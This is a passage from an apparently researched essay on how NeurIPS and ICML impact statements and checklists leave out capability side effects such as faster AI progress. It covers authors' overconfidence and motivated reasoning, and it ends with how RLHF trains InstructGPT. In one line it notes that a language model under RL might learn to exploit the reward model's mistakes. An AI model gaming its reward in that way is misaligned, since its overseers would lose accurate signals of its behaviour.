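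Gundlach and colleagues then reconstructed language models' efficiency gains up to 2023. They could account for a 3,360-fold improvement over the LSTM at 2023 compute levels. The switch to the transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7. The other improvements they counted contributed a combined factor of about 2.6.

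This partly supports the argument. A 2.6-fold improvement is worth having, but it came from several innovations, so researchers who say that their paper's small improvement changes little are probably right in the typical case.

Authors may not recognise the exceptions. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. It was 7.9-fold at an easy performance target and 29-fold at a harder one, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. Anyone who had tested the transformer only on small models would have missed most of its eventual effect. Rebalancing model size and data could also easily have seemed like a minor improvement, since it only changed how developers divided their compute.

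The larger figures are uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated them from models with at most 29 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while GPT-3 has 175 billion. They also measured compute savings, whereas Biggs and colleagues were writing about misuse, where even a small improvement could matter if it turned an obvious fake into a convincing one.

### The GPT-3 statement

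GPT-3 was in one sense only an improvement on existing models, in that OpenAI's researchers took a familiar design and made it ten times larger than earlier models of the same kind (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). They still wrote the longest impact statement of 2020. It briefly lists benefits, such as better search engines and help with grammar, then concentrates on harms. The researchers say they focused on harms to encourage work on reducing them.

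The statement first covers deliberate misuse, such as misinformation, spam, phishing and fraudulent academic essays. The researchers had monitored online forums where people discuss malware and fraud. They saw considerable talk of misuse after OpenAI released GPT-2, the previous model, in 2019, but fewer experiments since then and no successful deployments. Professional analysts told them they had seen no discernible change in the operations of highly skilled groups, such as state-sponsored hackers. The researchers judged that the threat from less skilled actors was not immediate, but that much more reliable models could change this.

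Most of the rest is about bias. Given the start of a sentence about an occupation, GPT-3 was more likely to continue with a male word than a female one for 83% of the 388 occupations tested. Five of the seven models described Black people in less favourable words than people of any other race in the comparison. In text about religion, words such as "violent" and "terrorism" appeared more often with Islam than with other faiths.

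The GPT-3 paper's impact statement ends with a short discussion of energy use. Training GPT-3 took several thousand petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with tens for GPT-2, but according to the paper, a trained model can generate 100 pages of text for a few cents' worth of electricity.

Brown and colleagues wrote a substantial statement, but they do not consider in it whether their paper might speed up AI development at other organisations. They come closest in two predictions. They suspect that AI researchers will eventually build language models reliable enough to attract more malicious actors, and they expect that algorithmic progress may make such models more efficient. In both, they treat progress as something that will happen anyway and do not ask what their own results might add to it. Their hope to coordinate with other developers concerns the problems that more reliable models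 would bring.

Elsewhere, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" encourages further progress. It reports that performance improved fairly predictably as models grew, and calls combining GPT-3's scale with newer techniques "a promising direction for future work". Any competitor could take that as advice. NeurIPS had not asked about effects on capability gains, so omitting them broke no rule, but the omission shows that even very thorough authors could leave capability out when they thought about harm.

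The omitted effect may have been large. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), a set of case studies by Ben Cottier, traces how other organisations came to build models like GPT-3. DeepMind and Google's AI laboratories already had the engineers, data and computing power. Cottier thinks they were held back by not realising how useful such models were, or how predictably the models improved with size. He ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the factor that most sped up the development of similar models. DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper.

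Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on the effects of scale, another organisation would have made an equivalent discovery about six months later. His 90% confidence interval is one to 18 months. The estimate is one researcher's judgement, and it covers more than the GPT-3 paper. Brown and colleagues could not have known the figure in 2020, but they could have raised the possibility that publishing would speed up other organisations' work.

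Some people at OpenAI may have had related concerns. Rethink Priorities estimates that the company held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months, apparently in part to delay wide access to a powerful model. Concern about access is slightly different from concern about competitors, who could learn from the paper without having the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an "acceleration risk", the risk that releasing GPT-4 might set off a race in which safety standards fall, bad norms spread and more advanced AI arrives sooner. OpenAI recruited people with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to the launch, such as its timing and publicity, would affect concrete signs of acceleration.

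The forecasters predicted that delaying the launch another six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter announcement than GPT-3's. OpenAI says it had already spent six months on safety work before the launch, partly because of acceleration risk, but it did not wait the further six. The report doesn't give figures for how much either step would have helped, and OpenAI calls its forecasting method experimental. The company also warns, based on recent launches, that keeping quiet may achieve little when people can easily try a new capability.

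## Checklists and standard sentences since 2021

NeurIPS required a separate broader impact statement only in 2020. For the 2021 conference it moved the subject into a checklist of short questions, which also covers reproducibility, research ethics and limitations. That year's programme chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), explained the change in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*. They had read authors' feedback on the 2020 rule and listened to a workshop about it, and concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to discuss it. They also hoped authors would think about these questions earlier, so they put the checklist in the paper template.

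Authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "n/a" and can add a short justification. In 2021 one question was about the work's potential negative impacts on society, and the chairs no longer asked about benefits. They generally preferred a "yes", but told authors that a "no" was sometimes fine and was not grounds for rejection. They also promised to tell reviewers to reward authors for being open about negative impacts. In 2020 a candid statement could give a reviewer a reason to flag the paper.

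The 2020 statement did not count towards the page limit, but any discussion of impacts in 2021 had to fit within it. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to give priority to societal impacts in the extra space, but authors could still use it for other material, such as another experiment.

### What authors wrote when they had a choice

Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion of societal impact in 768 of them, or 32.9%. In 2020, about 90% of papers had contained more than an opt-out. The 2021 discussions were also shorter, with a median of 113 words for those in the main body of a paper, over 20 fewer than the year before.

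The search may have missed some discussions. To check, Liu and colleagues read 12 of the 1,566 papers in which it had found none, and they found none either. But a sample that small can't rule out that the search missed a discussion in as many as a fifth of the 1,566, which would raise the true share of papers with a discussion to nearly half. Even so, many authors who would have written a paragraph under the 2020 rule evidently wrote nothing once they could choose.

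Liu and colleagues then took a random 30% of the statements, 231 in all, and sorted their contents into themes:

| What authors wrote | Statements | Share of the 231 |
|---|---|---|
| The work has benefits | 84 | 36% |
| Harm could follow if someone applies the method wrongly or outside its intended setting | 41 | 18% |
| Malicious people could use the work | 33 | 14% |
| Someone could take a particular step to reduce the harm | 26 | 11% |
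| Harm could come from biased data or a flawed earlier model | 23 | 10% |
| Theoretical work has no societal impact | 18 | 8% |
| The authors have already taken a step to reduce the harm | 5 | 2% |
| The benefits outweigh the harms | 2 | 1% |

Liu and colleagues give 14% for biased data, but 23 out of 231 is 10%. NeurIPS had asked only about harms, but more than a third of the statements discussed benefits, and some discussed only benefits. The most common harms included deepfakes, fake news and surveillance. A few harms were much more serious. One team wrote that its work could help someone develop biochemical weapons.

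Most of these harms depend on someone else's mistake or bad intentions. Liu and colleagues suggest that authors also consider what well-meaning users might do, which would cover capability side effects.

Two of the remedies in the sample are capability gains, or close to it. One team named the environmental harm of training transformers as a negative impact and offered its own algorithm as the solution, because it greatly reduces the computation transformers need. Liu and colleagues count this among the five cases in which authors had acted to address a harm. Another team proposed to reduce the risk of misaligned agents by fine-tuning them on data about human preferences, which is the approach behind RLHF. Both proposals may well reduce the harms the teams identified, but each could also speed up AI development.

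### Who is responsible

Many authors who named a harm left it to others to deal with. Liu and colleagues describe three such groups, though they do not count how often each came up. Some authors told practitioners to take care when applying the method, usually without much advice on how. Others left the problem to future research.

The remaining group was the authors' own subfield. Here authors argued that their paper shared the problems of all similar papers and added no new ones. In a paper on clustering (sorting data into groups), the researchers wrote that clustering in general raises issues of fairness and privacy, but that they expected no new negative impact "beyond what is already known". Some authors in 2020 had argued much the same about small improvements to existing technology. If everyone in a subfield uses this argument, nobody has to estimate how much their own paper added.

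Liu and colleagues worry that authors who write that the consequences are beyond their control may come to believe it more firmly. Their worry is plausible, but they did not test it, and authors who already believed this would write the same thing.

### What the ethics reviewers raised

NeurIPS also made some of its 2021 ethics reviews public, which it had not done in 2020. Liu and colleagues read all 96 public reviews, which covered 50 papers. Another 215 papers, all rejected, had ethics reviews that remained private. NeurIPS therefore sent at least 265 papers to ethics reviewers, about 20 times as many as in 2020. The public reviews come mostly from accepted papers, so they probably make the process look gentler than it was.

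About 70% of the reviews raised questions that required ethical judgement, such as whether a method could reinforce racial bias, whether the authors should have used a controversial dataset, or how the work might affect privacy. Another 22% concerned compliance, such as missing details about approval for research on people or animals. Liu and colleagues do not describe faster AI progress as one of the issues raised. One reviewer came fairly close by commenting on the environmental impact and financial cost of developing large models. Another reviewed a paper on scaling up image-recognition models, but Liu and colleagues quote only a comment about its datasets.

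The reviewers disagreed about the subfield argument. One thought that a paper on image generation raised no problems specific to its algorithm but, by advancing the state of the art, "inherits the ethical issues of the broader problem". That principle would also cover capability side effects. Another reviewer argued that because possible misuse was not unique to one paper's kind of image generator, it should not prevent acceptance. A third was dissatisfied with authors who admitted that their method needed a lot of data but replied, in effect, that every other method did too.

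Reviewers asked for additions to the paper in two thirds of the reviews and for removals in only 6%. They recommended identifying or discussing a problem about twice as often as doing something about it. Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews, and in every reply they were open to at least some of the suggestions. But they were still hoping to have their papers accepted, and NeurIPS didn't check whether they had made the changes unless acceptance depended on them, which was rare.

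### ICML's ready-made sentence

ICML later introduced a requirement much like the one NeurIPS had dropped. Authors had to put an impact statement in a separate section at the end of the paper, outside the page limit. ICML supplied two standard sentences for authors with little to say. In the first, authors state that their work aims to "advance the field of Machine Learning". In the second, they acknowledge many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

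Jessica Hullman, a co-author of both studies led by Nanayakkara and Liu, quotes the text in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. The text amused her because it sounded like what authors would think even without being asked for a statement.

The sentence that NeurIPS offered theorists in 2020 was a prediction that the work had no foreseeable consequences, and it could turn out to be wrong. ICML's text is almost impossible to refute, because authors who use it concede that there are consequences and report only their feeling that none needs a mention. The first sentence of ICML's text is the more interesting one for a reader who worries about capabilities. In it, authors state that their work is meant to advance machine learning, and they treat this as a reason not to discuss it further.

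Along with the standard sentence, ICML warned authors to consider whether anything did deserve discussion, because anyone who later reviewed the paper for ethical problems would see that they had used it. This should make researchers writing about face recognition, for example, more careful. It gives much less reason for care when the only harm a paper might do is speed up AI progress, since reviewers are unlikely to flag a paper for that.

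The counts by Ashurst and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues cover the 2020 and 2021 NeurIPS papers, so they cannot show how widely ICML's standard text is used. A simple text search would find most uses, because the wording is fixed. The results would still need interpretation, since an author may keep the two sentences after careful thought or simply leave the template unchanged.

Hullman proposed that authors discuss impacts in the related work section and cite existing criticism of similar technology there. Authors have little incentive to criticise their own work, and many are not trained to do it, but they do know how to find and cite papers. They also tend to write this section early, when they might still change course. Reviewers already know what to do when a paper leaves out an important reference.

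Some readers objected in the comments. One predicted that authors would look for any critical paper shortly before the deadline, then copy the same citations from year to year, and that researchers would compete to write the paper everyone had to cite, even if it was poor. The same reader asked what evidence there was that impact statements had any effect, and suggested exempting a random half of the papers and comparing the effects of the two groups a year later. Hullman replied that she was only trying to improve a requirement that would probably remain, not defending it.

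A randomised test seems a good idea, although effects on society would be very hard to measure. It would be more practical to measure whether authors changed anything about their work or its release. Hullman's proposal would help with capability side effects only if authors found the relevant criticism. Most of the discussion is among safety researchers, and somebody writing about optimisation has little reason to read it.

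### How the current wording leaves capability out

NeurIPS has kept the checklist. It rejects 2026 submissions without review if the checklist is missing, and publishes the answers with accepted papers. The answers can be brief, and a "no" or "n/a" is still generally no reason to reject a paper.

For foundational research, NeurIPS asks authors to point out any "direct path to any negative applications" they see. The hypothetical compute-saving method has no application of its own, and any harm would depend on what other developers decide to do with it. Its authors could therefore truthfully report nothing, even without the exemption for generic optimisation algorithms. The exemption removes any remaining doubt, because it excuses authors from mentioning even that their algorithm could speed up the training of deepfake models, so they would hardly feel obliged to mention faster training in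 general.

Some of the earlier wording would have given authors more reason to hesitate. In 2022, besides its warning about foundational research, NeurIPS listed the environmental impact of training huge models among its examples of harm. The 2026 checklist guidance includes neither, though the separate code of ethics still covers the environment. NeurIPS has also been inconsistent about whether a discussion of impacts is compulsory. In its *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers*, it said that submissions "are expected to include" one, while the checklist let authors answer that they had not.

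The general instructions on the NeurIPS website define "n/a" as "not applicable" or "not available". In the template that authors fill in, however, the guideline under the question about broader impacts defines it as a claim that the work has no societal impact. An author who means that the question does not fit the paper may therefore appear to claim that the work has no societal impact, so a simple count of "n/a" answers is a poor measure of what authors believe.

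In 2024 ICML also gave a "direct path to negative applications" as an example of what to discuss. By 2025 its *Publication Ethics* policy expected a reasonable effort to identify risks "directly associated" with the work, but allowed for "general-purpose methods being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways". The 2026 policy, *Research Ethics*, contains the same passage.

Read strictly, this allowance does not quite cover capability side effects, because authors can foresee that developers will use a better training method to train better models. ICML also says only that authors need not address such risks "comprehensively", so it may still want a sentence or two. But the harm from faster progress is disputed, and an author can easily call it speculative. A reviewer who disagreed would struggle to flag the paper, because the categories ICML provides cover bias, harmful applications,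 research practice, privacy and security, the law, and misconduct. The nearest category is "Inappropriate Potential Applications & Impact", and its example is weapons.

In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) trained small language models on about 17,000 records of a stronger model carrying out machine-learning research tasks. The trained models scored between 6% and 9% higher on average on a benchmark of such tasks. Improving this skill could speed up AI development, but it is hard to point to a direct path to a negative application. Cai and colleagues discuss broader impacts in an appendix, but the checklist guidance did not require them to consider the pace of AI progress there.

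The other is closer to a true side effect, because its main purpose was measurement. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how far AI agents could improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks. The agents relied mostly on routine engineering, so the researchers wrote add-on instructions to help them generate ideas and manage experiments. With these, Claude Opus's average improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1%. The paper therefore shows both where the agents fall short and how to make them better. Under ICML's wording, the researchers could reasonably treat its effect on AI progress as speculative.

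Without these exemptions, thousands of authors would have to write much the same paragraph about remote harms, and few people would read it. Exempting small improvements makes sense if most of them really are small, but neither conference asks authors to check whether theirs is an exception.

In 2024, NeurIPS also tried a language model assistant for authors filling in the checklist. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes the checklist as a way to avoid mistakes that could lead to rejection. An assistant could plausibly help with this, for example by pointing out a missing justification. It probably wouldn't help much with capability side effects if it judged answers by NeurIPS's guidance, since an author who left them out would have followed that guidance correctly.

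### Six answers from 2026

The checklists in two further papers illustrate what authors now write, though they are not a representative sample. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes a system at Meta that does the work of a machine-learning engineer. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines how the successive layers of a language model partly cancel each other's output. The second paper belongs to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, which is popular among safety researchers.

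| Question | Li and colleagues | Patrawala and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Does the research conform to the code of ethics? | Yes. It "followed the NeurIPS Code of Ethics". | Yes. Writing the paper harmed nothing, and the datasets are public. |
| Does the paper discuss positive and negative impacts on society? | No. It covers benefits, but does not yet discuss risks as concretely. | Not applicable. The authors do not believe there are direct impacts. |
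| Does it describe safeguards for releasing risky models or data? | Not applicable. The authors release nothing of the kind. | Not applicable. The authors do not believe the work poses such risks. |

None of the six answers mentions faster AI progress. Patrawala and colleagues write in their introduction that interpretability has led to new techniques for "building, monitoring, and controlling language models", so they evidently think the field has practical effects. Their checklist answer covers only the direct impacts of their own paper. The answer is brief but reasonable, since the paper mainly describes something that models already do.

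Li and colleagues gave a more revealing answer. Their system uses Claude Opus 4.8 to propose changes to a model that ranks search suggestions, write the code, train the new version and keep the change if the model improves. In 31 days it completed 1,097 experiments and kept 325 of the changes. The final model increased the number of searches by 0.23% in a test on real users. Engineers set the goals, redirected the system when progress stalled and reviewed the result.

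In the checklist, they admit that their discussion of impacts is one-sided and name five risks they did not cover in enough detail: badly specified goals, overfitting to the evaluation data, unsafe changes to models, greater use of computing power, and unequal effects on different users. This "no" is unusually specific and more informative than many "yes" answers, but NeurIPS did not require them to add the missing discussion.

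Their broader impact section describes a mechanism for faster AI progress, although faster progress is not among the five. In what they call a "flywheel", better agents find more improvements, the improvements yield data for judging later changes more accurately, and better judgement makes the agents smarter. They add that returns diminish within a single campaign unless the agents get new ideas to explore. They advise the field to prepare for agents that routinely contribute to machine-learning research, and call for careful verification, proper credit for the people involved and human accountability. They do not discuss whether such research might move too fast.

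They could have argued convincingly that their contribution to this was small. The system improved one company's search suggestions, and they cite a similar system at YouTube, which suggests that others would have published the idea anyway. NeurIPS didn't ask them for that argument, so reviewers had no chance to test it.

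## How accurately authors predict the fate of their own papers

A conference cannot easily check whether an impact statement came true, but it can check how well authors predict their papers' chances of acceptance. NeurIPS did this in 2021, the first year of its checklist, and found that most authors were far too optimistic.

### What authors expected and what happened

Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, surveyed the 23,882 authors who had submitted 9,034 papers to NeurIPS. Four days after the deadline, they asked every author to estimate the percentage chance that NeurIPS would accept each of their papers. They told authors that the conference had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years. Authors with several papers also ranked them by scientific contribution. In August, when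 authors had seen their first reviews but not the final decisions, the researchers asked whether the reviews had changed their opinion of their paper.

The median predicted chance of acceptance was 70% and the mean was 67.7%, but NeurIPS accepted 25.8% of submissions. More than 5% of responses put a paper's chance at 100%, and fewer than 15% put it below 40%.

The researchers received 9,907 predictions, about 27% of the possible total. Confident authors may have been more likely to respond, but respondents' papers were hardly better than the rest, since 27% of the responses concerned papers that NeurIPS went on to accept. Some authors may also have exaggerated their confidence. The researchers promised confidentiality, but four of them were the conference's programme chairs, and an author who feared a leak to the reviewers had a reason to sound confident. Exaggeration may explain part of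 the gap of more than 40 percentage points, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

Peer review is also inconsistent. NeurIPS sent 10% of that year's submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. If each committee accepted about a quarter of its papers, a paper accepted by one had, on average, only a slightly better than even chance with the other. Even authors who knew their paper was one of the better ones usually had little reason to predict a 70% chance of acceptance.

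### Calibration

Authors are well calibrated if NeurIPS accepts about 30% of the papers they give a 30% chance of acceptance, and likewise for other probabilities. Rastogi and colleagues found that predictions up to about 35% were quite well calibrated. Above that, predictions had no correlation with the acceptance rate, and NeurIPS accepted papers given a 90% chance about as often as those given 40%.

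The researchers compared groups of authors using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted chance of acceptance and the outcome (1 for accepted, 0 for rejected). An author who predicted 70% scores 0.09 if the paper is accepted and 0.49 if it is rejected, so lower scores are better. The table compares the authors' average scores with those of hypothetical forecasters who give every paper the same chance, at a conference that accepts a quarter of papers.

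| Forecaster | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always says 25% | 0.19 |
| Always says 50% | 0.25 |
| Authors whom NeurIPS had invited to oversee reviewers | 0.33 |
| Authors whom NeurIPS had invited to review | 0.36 |
| Male authors | 0.40 |
| Female authors | 0.44 |
| Always says 80% | 0.49 |

Someone who knew nothing about the papers and always answered 50% would have predicted more accurately than every group of authors in the table. Authors would have done better still by repeating the hint in the question. Their overconfidence more than cancelled the advantage of knowing their own papers. Reviewing experience seems to help somewhat. The difference between men and women is statistically significant but small.

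The few low predictions were the informative ones. If capability side effects work similarly, readers should take an author's admission of a large effect more seriously than a reassurance that the effect is small. This is only an analogy, and acceptance is much easier to predict. The authors knew the past acceptance rate, the event was clearly defined, and they learned the result within four months. An author estimating a side effect has no such rate to start from and may never learn the answer.

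### Co-authors and reviews

Rastogi and colleagues also compared how people who had co-written the same two papers ranked them. When neither person ranked the papers equally, they disagreed about which contributed more 32% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Authors' rankings conflicted with the conference's decisions slightly more often, in 34% of the cases where NeurIPS accepted one paper and rejected the other. The researchers suggest that an objective ranking of papers may be impossible.

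Co-authors may disagree because each favours the paper they did more work on. Whatever the cause, a single statement from a team can hide a good deal of disagreement. Most of the authors who answered the 2020 survey had written their impact statements with their co-authors, so readers saw only the version the team agreed on. To find out how uncertain an estimate is, a conference could ask each author separately.

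Authors distinguished between a paper's merit and its chance of acceptance. In 7.4% of the comparisons where they clearly ranked two papers on both, they expected the paper they thought better to have the lower chance.

About half of respondents said their opinion of their paper's contribution had changed after they read the reviews. Even among those whose papers NeurIPS later rejected, more than 30% said their opinion had improved. They may have explained away the criticism, or the reviewers may have pointed out real merits, and the survey cannot distinguish between the two. The response rate was only 12.3%, and the responses came disproportionately from authors who had done well, because some with bad reviews had already withdrawn their papers.

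### How motivated reasoning works

The authors knew their own papers well and had seen few of the thousands of others, which could explain their optimism without wishful thinking. Psychologists have tried to isolate the part of such errors that comes from wanting a particular answer.

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed this research and argued that people cannot simply believe whatever they like. They try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion they want only if they succeed. But their search of memory is biased. They recall facts and rules that support that conclusion, and feel objective because they do not notice that they would have recalled others if they had wanted the opposite.

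In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the danger as minor. In a later experiment, Sherman and Kunda gave people a detailed account of a study linking caffeine to a disease. People threatened by the result rated the study's methods as less sound and listed fewer strengths in them. But they still rated the stronger parts of the study above the weaker ones, so they had read it carefully despite their bias.

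Existing beliefs limit how far people can change their views. In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and Carlsmith got people to describe a boring task as very enjoyable. Those people later rated it 1.35 on average on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with about −0.45 for people who had not praised it. They had come to like the task somewhat more, but far less than they had told others.

By this account, a safety researcher who wants to believe that a side effect is small needs a respectable argument for it. One such argument is that someone else would have done the work anyway, which outsiders can rarely check.

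Kunda acknowledges that in many of the experiments, people with different interests may have already held different beliefs. Smokers, for example, may have thought smoking fairly safe before they read any evidence against it. Similarly, some safety researchers may have chosen their projects because they already thought the side effects would be small, so holding an opinion that suits their interests does not prove that those interests produced it.

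### A mock lawsuit

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by assigning people's interests at random. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments that did this with an imaginary lawsuit, which *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes in detail. A plaintiff sues for $100,000 after a motorcycle and a car collide. The experimenters assigned each participant to be the plaintiff or the defendant, and gave both sides the same 27 pages of evidence. Before negotiating, the participants predicted how much a judge who had read the same evidence had awarded.

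On average, the plaintiffs' predictions were almost twice as high as the defendants'. Roles were assigned at random, so earlier beliefs about accidents or courts cannot explain the difference. Pairs with very different predictions were also much more likely to end up in a costly dispute.

The bias did not appear when participants learned which side they were on only after reading the evidence. It therefore seems to arise as people read, and Babcock and Loewenstein attribute it to selective evaluation of the information. Authors know from the start that they are judging their own work, so a conference cannot remove the bias this way, but it could ask a researcher with no stake in the paper to make the same estimate.

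Many participants in such experiments are students, but professional training does not seem to remove the bias. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 law students, cite earlier research in which practising lawyers also made self-serving judgements when representing one side.

### Seeing bias in others

People who know about these biases tend to think they apply mainly to others. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, described eight common biases to 24 Stanford students and asked how strongly they and the average American showed each one. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated themselves 5.31 on average and the average American 6.75. Another class of 30 students compared themselves with their classmates, and the difference was smaller but still clear (5.05 against 5.85).

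In the second study, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on qualities such as dependability and selfishness. Seventy-nine rated themselves better than average overall. The researchers then told them that 70% to 80% of people do this, and asked how an objective measure would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 (24%) said it would rate them less favorably than they had rated themselves. Most said their ratings were accurate, and 13% thought they had been too modest. If about half of the 91 students really were better than average, about 34 of the 79 had overrated themselves, well above the 19 who admitted it.

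In the third study, pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence. The experimenters gave one student in each pair a high score and the other a low score, regardless of their answers. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the high scorer considered the test more valid. On a scale from 1 to 7, the high scorers in those pairs rated its validity at 4.53 and the low scorers at 2.13. The students then read a description of this self-protective tendency and judged how much it had affected them and their partners. They thought their partner's score had influenced their partner's opinion (4.30) more than their own score had influenced their own (3.57). Almost all of this difference came from the high scorers, who readily attributed a partner's opinion to the partner's low score.

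Those samples were small, but the main results have held up. *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) repeated the first two studies with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States. Participants again rated themselves as less biased than others, by about one standard deviation. In the largest sample, of 621 people, 82% did not admit to rating themselves too favourably. That figure includes people who had not called themselves better than average, so it is not quite comparable with the 76% in the original study.

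Pronin and colleagues found that people admit to visible faults, such as procrastination, as readily as they attribute them to others. When Chandrashekar and colleagues replicated the work with larger samples, they found instead that people see themselves as less prone than others to these faults, though the difference is smaller than for bias.

A conference would therefore learn little by asking authors whether their self-assessment was biased. Critics who accuse other researchers of motivated reasoning, as some did in the 2026 dispute over alignment research, are as likely as anyone to overlook it in themselves.

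### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

Warning people about the bias did not help in the mock lawsuit either. Participants who were warned expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to consider themselves immune, and they were no more likely to settle. Babcock and colleagues therefore tried a different approach with 98 business students, who had 30 minutes to negotiate in pairs. Each side paid $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes without a settlement. The results counted towards the students' course grades, and students also earned a reward for accurately predicting the judge's award.

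In about half the pairs, both students first read that people in a dispute often overlook the weak points of their case and are then surprised by the judge's ruling. The instructions ended with a request to "please list the weaknesses in your own case".

| | No list | Both sides listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Average gap between the two sides' predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
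| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The pairs without a list were also rewarded for accuracy but remained biased, so the reward alone was not enough. Making the list nearly removed the bias. The remaining gap of $4,676 could be due to chance, although with only 23 pairs the true average could also be nearly $17,000. The researchers combined the list with a warning and didn't test the list alone, but the warning probably contributed little, since the earlier one had failed.

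Less bias does not necessarily mean more accuracy, because two people can agree on a wrong prediction. Babcock and colleagues report how far apart the two sides' predictions were, but not how close either came to the $30,560 the judge had awarded.

### Wording an impact question

The current NeurIPS checklist includes a question on whether the paper discusses its impacts, which authors can answer without looking for evidence against their own view. A question modelled on the lawsuit experiment would have them list the best reasons to think their paper will speed up AI progress more than they expect. Authors who think a rival would soon have published the same method might then have to consider whether the rival has stalled, or whether the largest developers could adopt the method within weeks.

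Precise questions should also help. Kunda describes research by Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg, who found that people flatter themselves more about vague qualities than about clearly defined ones, because they can choose a definition that suits them. "Broader impact" is vague, and authors would have less freedom to choose a flattering definition if a conference asked how much computing power the method could save a developer, and how soon someone else would have found it.

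In experiments by Tetlock, people who expected to justify their judgements to others reasoned more carefully, but only if they learned this before they saw the evidence. Authors who first read the question on the day of the deadline have already formed their opinion of the paper. Tetlock's participants also had no preferred conclusion. Kunda suspects that people who do have one may respond to higher stakes by building a better argument for it, so expecting to answer to reviewers could backfire. As of 1990, nobody had seriously tested this.

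Neither the opponents nor the judge saw the students' lists. But reviewers read impact statements, so authors have a reason to list only harmless weaknesses in them. A conference could ask authors to make a private list before writing the statement, but it couldn't check whether they had.

These suggestions are all extrapolations, because the people in these studies judged the merit or prospects of a paper, a court award, a piece of evidence or themselves. None of the researchers measured how wrong authors are about capability side effects, or even whether they tend to overestimate or underestimate them. To do that, they would need a reliable figure for the true effect. Even a careful outside estimate, such as Cottier's for GPT-3, can be too uncertain to serve as one.

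### Time, method and reward

Authors may also misjudge their work for reasons that have little to do with bias. In *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 researchers from various areas of computer science about the unintended consequences of their work. The researchers generally thought it important to consider such consequences but rarely did so, mainly because they had no formal process or strategy for it and because fast progress and publication take priority in academia.

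Twenty interviews are too few to show how common each obstacle is. People who neglect something they call important also have a motive to blame their circumstances, and Kunda's theory predicts that they will find respectable reasons, such as a lack of time or guidance. But the obstacles are real. Most authors in the 2020 survey had spent little time on their statements, and neither NeurIPS nor ICML gives authors a method for estimating a counterfactual effect.

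The two explanations predict different mistakes. Authors who lack time or a method should err in both directions, and many will make no estimate. Motivated reasoning should lead authors with the same interests to err in the same direction. A conference could test this by giving a random group of authors a worked method and more time. If their estimates became less scattered but still mostly differed from an independent assessor's in the direction that suited them, motivated reasoning would be the more likely cause of the remaining error.

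Do and colleagues discuss bringing in more diverse perspectives through community participation and giving researchers stronger incentives to investigate consequences. Community participation suits harms such as surveillance, which the people affected can often describe better than the authors can. It is less useful for capability side effects, because few people outside the field could say how far behind a rival team is. Incentives may matter more for these side effects. To estimate them properly, authors would have to run extra capability tests and find out what other teams are working on, and conferences currently give them almost no credit for either.

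## Paul Christiano's assessment of his work on human feedback

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has given a numerical estimate of how much his own work sped up AI. He helped to develop RLHF at OpenAI, where he worked from 2017 to the start of 2021. Some other safety researchers came to think that this work had done more harm than good. Christiano (2023) explained why he still stood by it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, and then argued with his critics in the comments on LessWrong. No conference had asked him for this assessment, and it dealt directly with capabilities, which almost no impact statements do.

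### How RLHF works and what Christiano did

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step is called supervised training. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. From these rankings the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score. If answers A and B have scores a and b, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

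1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50%, and if the first leads by two points, it is 88%. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to score higher. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the supervised model, because it might otherwise learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. Much of the later dispute is about how much the ranking and reinforcement learning added to the supervised training.

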